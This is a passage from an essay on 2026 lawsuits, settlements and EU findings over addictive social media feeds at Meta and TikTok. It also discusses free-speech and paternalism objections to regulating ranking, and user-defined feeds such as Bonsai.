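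Later that month, Meta settled with a much larger group of states two weeks into their trial, and the judge approved the agreement within hours. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. By default, users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day and have no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. The night-time block protects a minimum period for sleep, and a designer could have added it years ago, but it doesn't change the ranking during the rest of the day.

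The agreement also tries to deal with competition. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that about 30% of the money, some $5.3 billion, depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting limits like Meta's and making matching payments. Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. One would expect these conditions from a company worried about losing users to its rivals, although Meta also has an interest in making them pay.

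The amount probably won't change Meta's incentives much by itself. The company made about $16 billion in profit in one quarter, so $1.7 billion a year is less than 3% of its profit at that rate. The payment also doesn't grow if teenagers use the apps more, so an extra minute of permitted viewing earns Meta as much as before. Lawsuits by individual users are different, since a company that harms more people can expect to pay more damages. If the Los Angeles verdict survives the appeals, similar cases could tie what companies pay, at least roughly, to the harm they cause.

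The settlement affects the ranking in one way. According to the California Attorney General's office, users under 18 will be able to choose a feed that no algorithm personalises. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, adds that parents can make this feed the default. But perhaps few teenagers will switch to it themselves. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* cites an internal document from the trial showing that 1.8% of teens used "Take a Break", an optional Instagram feature that prompted them to close the app. Stocktonia quotes an appeal to Meta to make the non-personalised feed the default for all teenagers, which would remove the need to switch.

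By far the largest penalty against Meta in 2026 was for misleading users, not for addictive design. In October another New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled users about privacy and about how it handled hate speech and misinformation, as *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports. Meta says it will win on appeal. The first New Mexico verdict also concerned misleading statements. American law seems to hold a company liable more easily for what it says about its product than for how the product ranks posts, which gives a company that measures a harm some reason to say less about it.

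### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from their recommender systems. Under this law, the European Commission can criticise a ranking objective directly.

In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the Act through its addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission said TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could presumably compute both from its own logs, so the Commission was in effect accusing it of not using something it could measure.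 The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested night-time breaks, an end to infinite scroll and changes to the recommender.

In November the Commission issued further preliminary findings, about what TikTok's algorithm shows people. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* gives the example of someone who watches videos about weight loss and is then shown more and more of them, which could worsen an eating disorder. People can press a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over such requests. The Commission's possible remedies include giving more weight to what users say they want and no longer using viewing time as a signal. TikTok calls some of the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe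 Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*.

| Decision in 2026 | Status | Effect on the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, March | Meta and YouTube have appealed | None |
| New Mexico order, August | Meta said it would appeal | None, because the judge declined to change the algorithm |
| Settlement with the states, August | The judge has approved it | Under-18s can choose a feed without personalisation |
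| Commission on TikTok, February | Preliminary | Asks TikTok to adapt its recommender, but concentrates on other features |
| Commission on TikTok, November | Preliminary | Proposes dropping viewing time and giving stated preferences more weight |

The November findings come closest to changing what a major platform optimises, but they aren't binding, and TikTok can still respond or offer changes. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Whether that is enough depends on how much TikTok would lose by complying. If dropping viewing time as a target cost it 10% of its revenue every year, a single 6% fine would be cheaper, so the Commission would have to keep penalising it.

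Removing viewing time wouldn't put welfare into the objective either, since TikTok could rank by likes and shares instead. The November remedies would also do little about the late-night use the Commission raised in February.

### Is a ranking protected speech?

Critics of the American lawsuits argue that a court can't punish a feed's design without punishing speech. They say autoplay by itself harms nobody, because people stay on a feed for its content, and few would stay up late watching an endless series of videos about tax forms. Newspaper editors also choose and order what other people have written, and the First Amendment protects them. If a company has to pay damages because its selection was too absorbing, it may remove lawful material that many people value, just to be safe.

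Plaintiffs try to avoid this objection by attacking features that work the same way whatever the content. Goldman (2024) isn't persuaded. In *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”*, he "vigorously" disagrees with the two 2023 rulings that let the lawsuits proceed despite Section 230. He also objects to school districts blaming social media for student problems that have many overlapping causes.

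The argument is weaker against a rule that an app must close at midnight, because the rule applies equally to a lecture and a prank. It is strongest against remedies that would put a neglected variable into the objective. An order to rank posts by predicted regret instead of watch time, for example, would tell a company which speech to put first.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. It expressly didn't decide whether this is also true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A ranking based purely on watch time might therefore have less First Amendment protection than one that reflects a view about what is good for people. If so, a government could more easily restrict watch-time rankings than require platforms to rank by what is good for people.

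Meta is challenging California's restrictions on personalised feeds. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) notes an appeal court's ruling that Meta must take part individually in a challenge to the restrictions as they apply to its own services. Common Dreams' *'Historic Day': New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion* reports a related argument about the $25 billion privacy case from Meta's chief legal officer, who said that the suit seeks to impose "a tax on speech". That argument is harder to accept when applied to Meta's statements about its own practices, because consumer law has long punished businesses for misleading their customers.

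### The charge of paternalism

Even if a company had every reason to use a welfare model, someone would still have to decide what it measures. A service that hides a video because it predicts the viewer will regret watching it overrules her choice for her own good, and many people would object even if the prediction were right.

The predictions are often wrong, which strengthens the objection. Suppose 1,000 people want to watch a long film at midnight, and a survey suggests that 600 of them will regret it. If the service hides the film from everyone, it takes something worthwhile from the other 400. Some of them may work night shifts, and others may know they will be tired and think the film is worth it. The service can try to tell the two groups apart, but the satisfaction models that platforms use predict individual answers poorly.

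The choice of variable can also impose a disputed view of a good life. For example, a model of momentary happiness would rank a harrowing documentary lower than a model based on knowledge would. If the company's staff choose the variable, they impose their own values on people who never agreed to them. If a government chooses it, that government gains influence over what millions of people see, and a later government may use that influence for worse ends.

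The usual reply is that an engagement target is also a choice made for users. The company chose to count minutes of viewing but not hours of sleep, without asking viewers. No ranking is neutral, since even a chronological feed favours people who post often.

This reply shows that a company can't avoid responsibility by pointing to clicks, but some ways of ranking content may still respect the viewer more than others. An engagement ranking at least responds to what each viewer does, whereas an expert's list of healthy content may ignore her completely. A welfare model is easier to defend if it predicts the viewer's own later judgement, such as whether she will be glad the next morning that she watched. It is easier still if she can see what the model is doing and switch it off.

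The objection also has less force for children, whose parents already set their bedtimes. The settlement with the states relies on this by limiting only users under 18 and letting parents lift the limits. The objection is weaker, too, when the harm falls on other people. A rule that protects a sleeping partner or a pedestrian isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't restrict anyone for their own good.

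### Letting users say what the feed is for

A service can ask people what they want from their feeds instead of choosing the variable itself. The sliders in the earlier experiments on X did this with a fixed list of values. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that lets people use their own words. For example, a user might ask for news about marine biology and posts from close friends, but no arguments about politics.

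The system turns this description into a feed in four stages. It plans what the feed should contain, finds posts from suitable sources, filters out the ones that don't fit, and ranks the rest. The user can inspect and change what it does along the way, so if too many posts about aquariums get through, she can correct the filter instead of relying on the algorithm to detect her lack of interest.

The researchers tried Bonsai with 15 Bluesky users over several days. Participants used it to find new material and remove irrelevant or toxic posts. They could also separate what they wanted to read from what they tended to click on, which an engagement ranking can't do. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and they wanted to understand how the system chose posts before they trusted it.

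A test with fifteen people over a few days can show that such a system is usable, but not that it improves anyone's life. People who agree to test a new feed builder are probably more willing than most to spend time on one. If about 2% of teenagers used a feature that only prompted them to take a break, the share who would write and maintain a description of their ideal feed may also be small. A platform could reduce the effort by offering ready-made descriptions, but whoever wrote them or picked the default would again be choosing for everyone else.

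Stated aims can also be incomplete or too flattering. Someone may ask for long articles about economics because she would like to be a person who reads them, then open another app when they arrive. She may not mention sleep if she is asked only what the feed should contain. A service could separately ask her each morning to choose a closing time, which the app would enforce that night. The company would then no longer be secretly choosing between her morning and evening wishes.

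User control doesn't remove the commercial problem. If people who write their own feeds watch less, a company that earns its money from advertising has a reason to make the feature hard to find. On Bluesky, researchers could test Bonsai without persuading the platform to change its ranking. On a closed platform, they would need the owner's cooperation or a law that required it.

Individual settings also can't solve a problem that depends on what everyone does. A student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there can use her settings to get a better feed, but not to get everyone to leave together.
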